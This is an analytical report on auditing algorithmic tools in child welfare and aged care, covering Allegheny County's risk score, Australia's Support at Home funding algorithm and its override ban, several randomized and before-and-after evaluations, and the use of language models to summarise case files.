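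The county changed the bands several times while using the second version of the model, so an auditor needs to know when each set of rules applied as well as which software version was in use. The number of families in each band can also change when the rules stay the same. The 20 groups come from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, when 15% of the children would have scored 18 or higher. If families' public records have grown longer since then, more than 15% will score that high today, and investigations will rise even though nobody lowered the threshold.

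### One score for the whole household

The model scores each child separately, but the screener sees only the household's highest score or a single label based on it. The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. Under the county's rules the family is high risk and the default is to investigate, although the five-year-old's own score is relatively low.

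The county looks beyond that child because its staff must assess every child on a referral, as they had to before the tool existed. County documents describe the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary". An investigator who came about the five-year-old might find that the fifteen-year-old was the one in danger.

Still, the rule has a large effect on how many families the county investigates. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or higher, and siblings' scores were unrelated, the share of households with *n* children above the line would be:

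Share above the line = 1 − 0.85^*n*

If siblings' scores were independent, using the highest score in each household would select 15% of households with one child, 28% with two and 39% with three. The true increase is smaller because siblings share a family history and tend to have similar scores. Under the same assumption of independence, a county would have to raise the threshold from 18 to 20 to select about 15% of three-child families. Choosing the highest score can therefore matter as much as moving the threshold by two points. The developers recognized that this choice was important and wrote that how to present the scores had caused "considerable debate and discussion".

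To study the rule, the auditors obtained the county's de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables on matters such as earlier referrals, jail, juvenile probation and mental health care. The county also gave them the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors scored the old referrals with the model version in use in July 2021, then applied different grouping rules to the same scores.

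When each child kept their own score, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates, except for scores of 1 and 20. Under the county's household rule, 33% of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so larger families do not explain the gap.

Part of the gap between Black households and others comes from the records the model uses. If a parent has ever spent a night in the county jail, that record affects every later score, whatever the charge and whether or not a court convicted them. In the old referrals, 65% of Black households included someone with a jail record, compared with 40% of others. A referral that names more people is more likely to include someone with such a record, which raises the score for everyone. Among referrals that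 named five or more people, 47.4% of Black households scored above the threshold for a default investigation, compared with 30% of others.

The auditors then retrained the model without these permanent markers. The gap among the larger referrals fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. When comparing a child who was later removed with one who was not, the original model ranked the removed child higher 73.9% of the time, and the retrained model did so 73.7% of the time. The county could have dropped the markers with almost no loss of accuracy, though most of the gap would have remained.

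These percentages come from replaying old referrals, not from counting real investigations. They can't show that the high-risk labels were wrong, because children in some families may have been in more danger than children in others, and removal is too imperfect a measure to settle that. The audit's firmer finding is that the developers reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although the county acts on households. When the auditors measured accuracy by household, they sometimes found that the tool produced more false positives and ranked risk less accurately.

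The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. By then the county was using a third version of the model, and as far as the auditors knew, the bands were the same.

### What screeners do with the score

A software fault in the tool's first version produced wrong scores for some families, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) used the records to test whether screeners simply obey the tool. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They must have been relying on other information, such as what the caller said, and it was good enough to catch some of the errors.

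Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points, and would have differed by 20 if screeners had followed the tool every time. Some screeners disregarded a high score when they thought poverty was the main reason for it. The ACLU points out that much of this was probably guesswork, because the software does not show screeners the values behind a score.

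The comparison is slightly unfair, since the county never required staff to follow the tool every time and leaves the middle scores to their judgment. We also can't tell from a smaller racial gap whether the screeners kept more children safe. But both studies suggest that staff improve on the tool in some respects, which they can do only if they have the time. If the county left screener posts vacant to save money, the remaining staff would override fewer defaults. The county's decisions would then move closer to those the tool would make alone, even with no change to the model, the threshold or the written rules.

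### Australia's eight funding levels

Australia has gone further and barred staff from changing the result. Its Support at Home program pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering for older people living at home. An assessor interviews the person, for up to three hours if their needs are complex, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, an algorithm has used those answers to place people in one of eight funding levels, which ranged from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the program began. A second official, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person needs a place.

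The tool applies fixed rules and does not predict anything. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has said it is not aware of any AI in the assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The department's internal papers, released under freedom of information law as *Dot points on override* (2026), describe three steps. The algorithm first considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. In the papers, an official remarks that the government's published rules cover the first two steps but not the equations for the third.

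The order of the steps can matter a great deal to someone with dementia, who may be physically able to shower but forget to, or scald themselves. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate by the official who monitors the aged care system, warns that the algorithm may steer such people towards a low level before it takes their cognition into account. Assessors can describe the danger in a free-text box, but the algorithm does not use that text. Assessors can use it only for the support plan, which they write after the algorithm has set the funding.

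Senator David Pocock told a parliamentary hearing about a man with severe sight loss who could reach his toilet because he knew the layout of his house, but could not see dirt or tell his medicines apart. The algorithm put him at level two, and Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. The man's daughter used up her long-service leave to live with him while he waited for another assessment. Overrides are meant for cases like this, although this is only one account, from a critic.

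### How the override disappeared

In an early trial in 2022, actors played older people, and assessors could override the algorithm. A three-month national pilot followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. The department hired Taylor Fry, a firm of actuaries, to judge whether the data were fit for use. Taylor Fry listed the intended uses as building the classification system, helping with general policy work and developing "budget costings".

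The firm reviewed the data but not the model built from them. It noted that assessors rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to. This gap is worrying because the Inspector-General thinks the algorithm goes wrong in cases of dementia.

Taylor Fry also understood that further testing would help decide how much responsibility a human kept for the final decision. It thought it prudent to run a funding classification for a while without letting it affect anyone's money. It wrote that its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The department can therefore cite the review to support its data, but not the ban on overrides.

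The government seems to have decided to ban overrides as part of the 2024–25 Budget process. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports this, as does *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing of 1 April 2026. But the exchange quoted in the Medical Republic report is less clear. Greg Pugh, an official, mentioned the Budget when senators asked who had decided to use an algorithm. When they asked who had removed the override, he answered only that the decision was "made by government".

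The government presented that Budget in May 2024. The department now defends the algorithm partly by citing more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, a financial year that began in July 2024. If the reports are right, ministers removed the human check before that evidence existed.

Just before the program began, assessors learned from an updated manual that they could override a result to recommend either short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They could not move a person from one level of ongoing home support to another. The department also prepared a reply for anyone who asked about an exception for First Nations people, saying there would be none.

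The override button nevertheless stayed in the software, and the system prompts assessors who use it for a reason. The department said it would monitor use of the button and raise any departures from the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Those organisations share $1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so they have good reason to comply. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) still has a section on overriding the tool's recommendation. An auditor who looked only at the screen or the user guide could easily conclude that assessors are free to correct a funding level.

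### The case for removing discretion

Pugh told the hearing that under the previous program, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Overall, assessors put 20–25% of people in the highest of the program's four funding levels, but in some places they put as many as 60% there. He said some people received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds.

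The aged care minister, Sam Rae, made a related point when he said the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on what assessors document (quoted in HelloCare, 2026). The department also argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it fairly. This argument has some merit, because if the total is fixed, a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people in another, who never find out why.

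But these arguments support common rules better than they support a ban on exceptions. A large unspent balance could mean that assessors were too generous, or that people could not find a care worker to hire. An algorithm can also be consistent but inaccurate, as it would be if it underfunded everyone with dementia. The department already planned to monitor the button, so if the worry is about lenient assessors, it could allow overrides and look closely at the assessors who use them most.

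### Whether the cut-offs follow a spending figure

Nothing on the public record shows that officials set the boundaries between the eight levels to meet a spending total. Taylor Fry's mention of budget costings shows that the department meant to use the pilot to forecast costs, which any competent department would do. The link to the Budget is also weak evidence, because Australian governments settle most large programs through the Budget.

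The Inspector-General of Aged Care goes further than the released documents. She accepts that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but in her view it and other parts of the program also "operate as mechanisms for rationing access and limiting Commonwealth expenditure". She describes these effects as unintended, so her view doesn't establish that the tool was designed to limit spending. The absence of such an aim from the released documents doesn't rule it out either, because the department withheld large parts of them as internal deliberation or legal advice.

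The best place to look is the period between the pilot and the launch. When senators asked about validation, the department's secretary, Blair Comley, said it was difficult to say whether the final algorithm was "97 per cent the same" as the one tested. Small adjustments can move a lot of money. If two neighbouring levels are $10,000 a year apart, shifting the boundary so that 10,000 people fall into the lower one saves the government $100 million a year.

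An auditor should ask for a list of every change made after the pilot, with the reason for it and the forecast number of people at each level before and after. If clinicians proposed the changes and the finance staff then worked out the cost, the spending was a consequence of the clinicians' proposals. If the finance staff rejected a version as too expensive and the next one had higher boundaries, those boundaries were set partly to meet the budget goal.

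The government also decides how many places to release, so spending would still be limited even if the boundaries were drawn on purely clinical grounds. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for a continuing place after their assessment. The median time from first application to the start of services was 347 days. Someone could therefore be assigned the right level and still spend most of a year with no help. The government also gives some people a reduced offer at first, set at 60% of their funding according to the Inspector-General's recommendations.

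### What the reviews have found so far

Older people can ask the department to reconsider a funding level within 28 days. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 such requests, completed 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%). *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, gives a figure of 989 requests in five months, about 14 times the monthly rate in 2024–25, when there were 170 in the whole year.

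Neither figure measures how often the algorithm is wrong. People who ask for a review are the most dissatisfied, and many others are too ill or tired to ask. The reviewers probably have to apply the same legal rules as the delegates, so they can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a rule that doesn't suit the person. The rise in requests is easier to interpret, because when assessors can no longer correct a bad result themselves, the person has to complain.

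The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's finding that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had wrongly billed welfare recipients. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and publication of the rules, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

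The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because anyone with the equations could follow the calculation, but outsiders did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but could not yet say whether experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

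The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically right or estimate how many were wrong. It did find a weakness in the department's evidence, because the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics also have a theoretical reason to expect errors. The tool combines 11 validated questionnaires, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that their separate error rates compound. No outside body has compared the algorithm's results with clinicians' judgements of the same people, so how much the errors compound in practice is unknown.

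On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman reported, the Senate passed a bill that would let assessors overturn a result. The bill, sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock, covers cases where the tool has "under-identified" a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The House of Representatives would also have to pass it, but the governing Labor party controls the House and voted against the bill. In August the Senate backed a motion to abolish the tool, Aged Care Insite reported, but such a motion does not bind the government.

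Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had promised an alternative on the day the bill passed. Under his plan, an assessment organisation could refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured the person's needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought this fell well short of letting an independent clinician decide.

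The Ombudsman later recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower route, which the government expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee said flawed scoring was delaying care and driving up costs. If it is right about costs, the ban may not help the budget either.

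### Checking the override rules

An auditor should first find out who has the legal power to change a result, since job titles and software can mislead. In Australia, senators asked what a delegate was for if the delegate had to accept the algorithm's level. An official replied that the delegate provides a "check and balance" by confirming that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. This checks the data but leaves nobody at the assessment who can say that accurate data have produced a bad result.

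Whether staff can override a score upward, downward or both matters as much as whether they can override it at all. In an invented example, an algorithm assesses 1,000 people for home care, using levels that are $10,000 a year apart. Experienced assessors would say that it placed 80 people one level too low and 60 one level too high.

| Overrides allowed | People whose level staff correct | Change in yearly spending |
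|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| Upward only | 80 | +$800,000 |
| Downward only | 60 | −$600,000 |
| Both directions | 140 | +$200,000 |

An agency that allowed only downward overrides would save money and leave all 80 underfunded people as they were. The Australian bill would instead protect people whom the algorithm underfunds and leave the overfunded ones alone, which is kinder to the people assessed but costs more. If the total budget stayed the same and a place cost $30,000 a year, an extra $800,000 would mean about 27 fewer places for people in the queue. A legislature may well prefer that, but it should be aware of this trade-off when it decides.

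Written rules also reveal little about how much work an override takes. The auditor can sit with staff and time one, including the wait for a reply, and count the forms and approvals. If an override takes an hour and staff therefore make only a quarter of those they think justified, 60 of the 80 underfunded people will stay underfunded, even if the rules allow overrides in both directions. The auditor can also compare the effort in each direction. A hotline screener who needs a supervisor's approval to drop a case but not to open one will open more cases, particularly at the end of a shift.

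The agency should record every override with its direction, its reason and the result it replaced. Researchers could study Allegheny's screeners because records of both the scores and the decisions existed. Australian officials could not tell the April hearing how often delegates had challenged the algorithm. A count alone is hard to interpret, though. If staff never override the tool, it may be excellent, the rules may forbid overrides, or staff may have given up.

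A blind comparison would help to tell these apart. The auditor gives 200 past cases to clinicians who have not seen the algorithm's results and asks them to choose a level for each. Two clinicians should judge each case separately, because Australia's old system showed how much assessors can disagree. If both would have chosen a higher level than the algorithm did in 30 of the 200 cases, the algorithm is probably assigning between 10% and 20% of people too low a level by the clinicians' standards. If the department had run this test before the launch, it would have had a direct answer to Pocock.

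The auditor can also check the answers that staff enter. Some assessors who cannot change a result may alter the answers that produce it, as the foster care workers described earlier did when they raised children's scores to keep a placement intact. The auditor can plot how many people fall just above and just below each funding boundary, before and after the ban. A sudden increase just above a boundary would suggest that staff had learned which answers to give. Staff would then still be using discretion, but the agency would have no record of who used it or why.

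## Measuring the effects on safety and on spending

A model can rank families accurately and still leave children no safer. Staff may ignore the score, already know the family's history, or investigate the right family but have no service to offer it. To measure a tool's effect, an agency has to compare outcomes in cases that staff decided with the score against outcomes in similar cases they decided without it. It has to make this comparison separately for safety and for spending.

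### What to count

To measure safety, the agency needs a measure of harm that its own staff do not control, such as hospital treatment for injuries, rather than the number of children removed from their homes. It should also count investigations and placements, since it can reduce harm simply by intervening in more families. To measure spending, it should add up the cost of the tool, staff time on investigations, and the services and placements that follow, plus any costs shifted elsewhere.

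Counts of injuries and investigations have to be read together. If injuries among referred children fall by 10% and the number of investigations stays the same, staff are probably choosing better which families to investigate. If injuries fall by the same amount but investigations rise by a third, the improvement may have come from paying for extra investigators, which could be money well spent but is weak evidence for the score. If investigations fall and injuries do not rise, the county has saved money without harming children, provided the study was large enough to detect a rise. Serious injuries are rare, so a small study can easily report "no significant change" when the injury rate did change.

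A county that introduces a risk-scoring tool usually rewrites its rules and retrains its staff at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. In a randomized trial, staff see scores for a randomly chosen group of cases and not for the rest, so the other changes affect both groups alike.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

From November 2020 to March 2022, a large Colorado county ran a randomized trial of a risk-scoring tool at its child welfare hotline. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the results for 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which of the latest referrals to investigate. A worker looked up every referral in the tool, which showed scores from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families and nothing for the others. Families who were reported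 again stayed in the same group. No score triggered a default decision, and the investigators who later visited the home did not have the tool.

The researchers tracked the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each referral to exclude treatment prompted by an investigation. Where teams could see the score, children had about 13 injury-related admissions per 100, compared with 17 per 100 in the other group, a fall of 21%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 29%, so figures quoted from the trial may differ depending on the version used.

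Grimon and Mills rely mainly on a "harm index" that combines six kinds of hospital visit, including emergencies, injuries, exposure to drugs and confirmed maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a gap about nine times the size of the effect. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way they combined them, and none of the six reached the usual 5% significance level alone. But all six changed in the same direction, and other ways of combining them gave similar results.

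Access to the score did not detectably change the share of referrals that teams investigated, which was about 30%, but it must have changed which families they chose. Caseworkers found an injury in 6% of the investigated children when teams lacked the score and in 11% when they had it. Children whom the teams screened out also later had somewhat less harm when the teams had seen the score, which suggests that the teams were passing over fewer children in danger.

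Oddly, the teams were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Their meeting notes may explain why. When they had the score, they wrote more about siblings, custody and what had changed in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together the family's history, which left more time for the new allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any number would have had some of the same effect. A county that buys the same kind of model but requires staff to follow its ranking may therefore not get the same result.

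Removals and repeat referrals did not change detectably either. The result for removals provides almost no information because the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change, so it should not reassure a manager who fears that the tool will put more children in foster care.

#### The money

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that. Grimon and Mills put the public savings at $1.25 million, which they modelled instead of measuring. They estimated that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst 1% on the harm index, and multiplied that number by $62,500, a published figure for what a maltreated child costs in special education, criminal justice and health care. They note that many of the children may have been maltreated before the trial, but calculate that a quarter of the savings would still cover the tool's cost.

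The researchers had not registered in advance the analysis that produced the estimate of 20 children. The savings would also go to schools, courts and health insurers, probably over many years, so deducting $1.25 million from next year's child welfare budget would remove savings that the agency had not received.

Laying out the results with a column for each kind of effect makes it easier to see what is missing. This table uses the Colorado figures:

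| | Safety | Needless intervention | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Injury admissions per 100 children | Share of children investigated | Cost of the tool |
| Without the score | 17 | About 30% | None |
| With the score | 13 (p = 0.068) | No detectable change | About $280,000 over two years |
| Supporting evidence | Harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046) | Injury found in 11% of investigated children, up from 6% | $1.25 million in savings, modelled |
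| Gap | Harm that never led to a hospital visit | Number of families investigated without need, and the effect on them | Dollars spent on investigations, services and placements |

The safety column is the most complete because the researchers obtained hospital records. The agency could have filled much of the spending column from its own accounts, but filling the middle column would have required asking the families.

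Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the New Zealand study and helped build the Allegheny tools, also developed this tool with her colleagues. Her research centre managed the random assignment and shared the scores with Grimon and Mills, who did the analysis. The hospital data came from the state's hospital association, so the main result depends less on the developers.

### More placements in Northampton County

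The second trial points to a more expensive way of protecting children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual case records. When supervisors had the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

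If placements rose among the highest scores and stayed level elsewhere, the county was intervening more overall. At $60,000 per placement, the figure used in the earlier example of the hungry boy, five extra placements would cost more than the whole Colorado tool. That may be a good use of money if the children were in danger, but a council that bought the score to reduce its placement bill would not have achieved that.

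The fall in later referrals is also ambiguous, because some of it could result from the placements themselves. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours and teachers were reporting. Hospital records would help to settle this, as they did in Colorado, where injuries appeared to fall even though repeat referrals barely changed.

A third trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), evaluated a similar tool in another agency. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial randomized the tool by team and day, so a family reported without a score could be reported again later and get one. This made the two groups more alike over time and, together with the disruption of COVID-19, left the trial too weak to detect effects on children.

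### Allegheny before and after

Allegheny County introduced its hotline tool for everybody at once, so researchers have had to compare the years before August 2016 with the years after. The county hired two Stanford researchers who had not built the tool, and their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred before the change with about 34,000 referred afterwards. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the methods as strong, but "less robust than a gold-standard RCT".

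An investigation counted as accurate if staff took further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy improved at first, but part of the gain then faded, more quickly for Black children. Decisions to screen out children may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for those aged four to six. The county stopped requiring a home visit for that age group at the same time, so the score may not have caused the change. Across 11 call screeners, decisions did not become significantly more consistent, although consistency was one of the tool's aims.

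The share of children investigated had been falling before 2016, and the tool and its new rules stopped the decline. A manager who wanted fewer investigations would consider that a failure. Whether it was good for children depends on which extra families were investigated, and a 60-day follow-up in the agency's records gives only a rough idea of that.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) later evaluated an updated model, following children for 180 days. It compared about 20,000 children referred between October 2019 and March 2021 with the same 31,000 from before the tool. The county investigated about 2 percentage points more of the later group, mainly children in the high-risk band. After an investigation, it was 8 points less likely to accept the family for services. Repeat reports fell by 1.2 points among investigated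 children and by 1.4 points among those screened out.

Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points. They also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, which the county must investigate regardless of the score. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the tool could account for at most 1.2 points of the first drop. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from those of the policy changes around it or the pandemic, when many children were out of their teachers' sight.

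These results leave the effects on both safety and spending unclear. Investigating more families costs money, but providing fewer services and removing fewer children saves it. Staff may have opened fewer cases because families needed less help or because the county had less to offer them. Yearly figures for the county's spending on services per investigated family would help to distinguish between these explanations.

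#### When both kinds of error fall

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a fall in both points to some other improvement. The latest study of the Allegheny tool, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 that screeners were free to accept or reject. It counted a missed case when the county screened out a referral and a child on it entered foster care within six months, and a needless investigation when the county investigated but no child on the referral entered foster care in that period.

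| Per 1,000 referrals | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, white children | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Missed cases, Black children | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Needless investigations, white children | 370 | 356 |
| Needless investigations, Black children | 428 | 412 |

Both types of error fell for white and Black children, but both measures depend on placements, which may have changed for reasons unrelated to the tool. Among the abuse reports that the county had to investigate, the share followed by a placement fell by about a quarter for white children, from 5.8% to 4.3%, and by about a fifth for Black children, from 10.7% to 8.6%. Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, so a general decline in placements could account for the whole improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues could not run this check on missed cases directly, because the county never screens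 out reports that it must investigate.

The drop in needless investigations is more convincing, since a decline in placements would have raised that count. The count still fell, by 18% for both groups, when the researchers classed an investigation as needless only if caseworkers substantiated nothing. By that definition, it rose among the mandatory investigations.

The results also differ by score. Among low- and medium-risk families, needless investigations fell and missed cases stayed about the same, as better targeting would predict. In the highest band, where the default is to investigate, missed cases fell but investigations with no later placement rose, which suggests a lower threshold for those families. The researchers argue that this trade-off was worthwhile because missed cases are so harmful and because high-risk families may benefit from an investigation even if no child enters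 care. They did not measure the benefit to those families or the cost of the extra investigations.

The tool also narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points. Before the tool, the county investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 points more often than those involving white children. The gap narrowed most in the highest band. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction in the highest band lasted. The gap in removals within three months also narrowed by about half, but this result is significant only at the 10% level when the mandatory reports are the comparison group.

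Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. Rittenhouse did not build it. The county lets other researchers apply for the data, so someone with no stake in the tool could repeat the analysis.

#### The claim about deaths

Advocates make a much larger claim for Allegheny. FREOPP, an American think tank, writes that the tool's introduction "has been associated with" a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. The figure does not come from the two Stanford evaluations or the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, none of which measured deaths.

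The 23% fall is rightly described as "associated" with the tool, because a claim of cause and effect would be hard to sustain. Nobody had called the hotline beforehand in more than half of the county's maltreatment deaths and near-deaths, so if the 23% covers all of them, the tool would have had to prevent at least 46% of the rest. The developers counted 21 deaths and near-deaths after referrals, or about four a year. A 23% fall in that group would be one child a year, a change that chance can easily produce. Anyone who repeats the figure should be able to give the yearly counts, which children they include, and what happened over the same years in counties without a tool.

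### Models that failed before anyone used them

A tool can also fail an accuracy test, which costs less than a trial and should come first. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre funded by the English government, tested 32 models built from the records of four councils to predict whether a child's case would become more serious. None met the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk by the researchers' definition.

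Among 1,000 children of whom 100 are at risk, a model like that would flag 50 children, 20 of them at risk, and miss the other 80 who are at risk. It may still be usable even though 30 of the 50 flags are wrong. Allegheny's Hello Baby programme, described earlier, offers help based on predictions that are wrong about four times in five, and families can refuse. The 80 missed children are a bigger problem, particularly if a busy team assumes that families without a flag are safe. A council that used the flags to decide whose support to end would probably save money in the first year and find out later that it had missed those children.

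The small size of the English datasets may be part of the reason. The Colorado developers trained their model on about 500,000 records from across the state, far more than a single council could supply. A council considering a tool that worked elsewhere should therefore ask how accurate it is on local cases.

Japan stopped at the same stage. Its Children and Families Agency had spent about ¥1 billion developing a tool to advise officials on whether to take a child into temporary protective custody. Officials checked the tool's scores against about 100 past cases and judged around six in ten of the scores to be wrong, and in 2025 the agency postponed the launch, according to the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*. The agency had already spent the money, but no child had depended on the scores. A test like this protects children only if managers are free to act on a bad result, and an agency under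 pressure to show savings might have launched the tool anyway.

### Whether the threshold was right

The Colorado result is the best evidence that a score can help staff choose better among the families they have time to investigate. It does not show how many families they should investigate. In a hypothetical county, 100 of 1,000 referred children are in serious danger, and staff can investigate 300 families. Without a score they reach 45 of the 100 children, and with it they reach 55. A trial would measure that difference of 10, but not whether investigating another 100 families would reach 15 more children or only one, because both groups in the trial work within the same limit.

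The limit on investigations varies widely between places. The Colorado county investigated about 30% of referrals during the trial, while agencies across the United States screened in 47.1% in 2024. The county could be overlooking children at risk, or other agencies could be investigating families unnecessarily. A better risk score would improve results under either policy.

A score's effect on caseload also varies from place to place. Investigations stayed level in Colorado, rose slightly in Allegheny and fell in a large county in the western United States. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 observations from the western county, where a technical limit in the case management system meant that staff could see the score for only some referrals. The effects were modest. A supplier who uses one county's fall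 in investigations as a forecast for another ignores local rules and staffing. In an interview with Statecraft, *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, Allegheny's head of analytics, Alex Jutca, describes the score as a way to help decide where scarce caseworker time should go, but someone else has to decide how much of that time is available.

Researchers also disagree about whether a high score should trigger an investigation by default. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default with much of the improvement in Allegheny. Grimon and Mills found that one would have added little in Colorado. Among top-scoring children whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when they had. Teams that saw the score were already finding most of the children whom a default would have caught. The findings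 may differ because a group discusses each referral in the Colorado county, while in Allegheny a single screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor. A default may help more where staff have less time to discuss referrals.

To test the threshold, researchers need to know how an investigation affects families near it. In Allegheny, they can compare families just above the threshold for a default investigation with those just below it, who have nearly the same risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues have begun such a study. A county that hires more investigators could also run an experiment by randomly choosing which families just below the old threshold they visit first.

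Such an experiment has to be fairly large. If 10% of these children would otherwise come to serious harm and an investigation halves the risk, researchers would need about 430 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the invented price of $1,500 per investigation used earlier, the extra investigations would cost about $645,000 and prevent around 21 cases of serious harm. If the investigations did not help, the county would have put 430 families through them unnecessarily, but it would have good reason to stop investigating at that level of risk.

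## Checking language-model assistants that summarise and sort cases

A language model is software, trained on large amounts of text, that writes new text in response to instructions. Care agencies use these models to draft case notes, summarise files and prepare referrals for staff to sort. The output is usually prose instead of a risk score, so an auditor may find no training target or threshold to inspect.

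Suppose a social worker visits an 84-year-old widow and records 50 minutes of conversation, or about 7,000 words, which the tool turns into a 400-word draft. The widow mentioned slipping in the bath without hurting herself. Whether the draft includes this may depend on one line of the tool's instructions, such as "list current care needs briefly". If the draft omits the slip, the official who sets her budget may fund less help. That would save the council money but leave her at greater risk, even though nobody mentioned cost.

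If managers judge the tool only by how many assessments staff complete, staff also have a reason to accept a short draft without checking what is missing.

### What councils use and why they buy it

More than half of English councils were using language models in social work by August 2025 (Lepone, 2025, *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*). That year, 85 local authorities used the same transcription tool (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice?*). *AI in local government* (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found that councils most often used AI for note-taking, transcription and translation. In March 2026, central government asked councils for evidence because it had "limited information" on how children's social care used AI (*AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, 2026).

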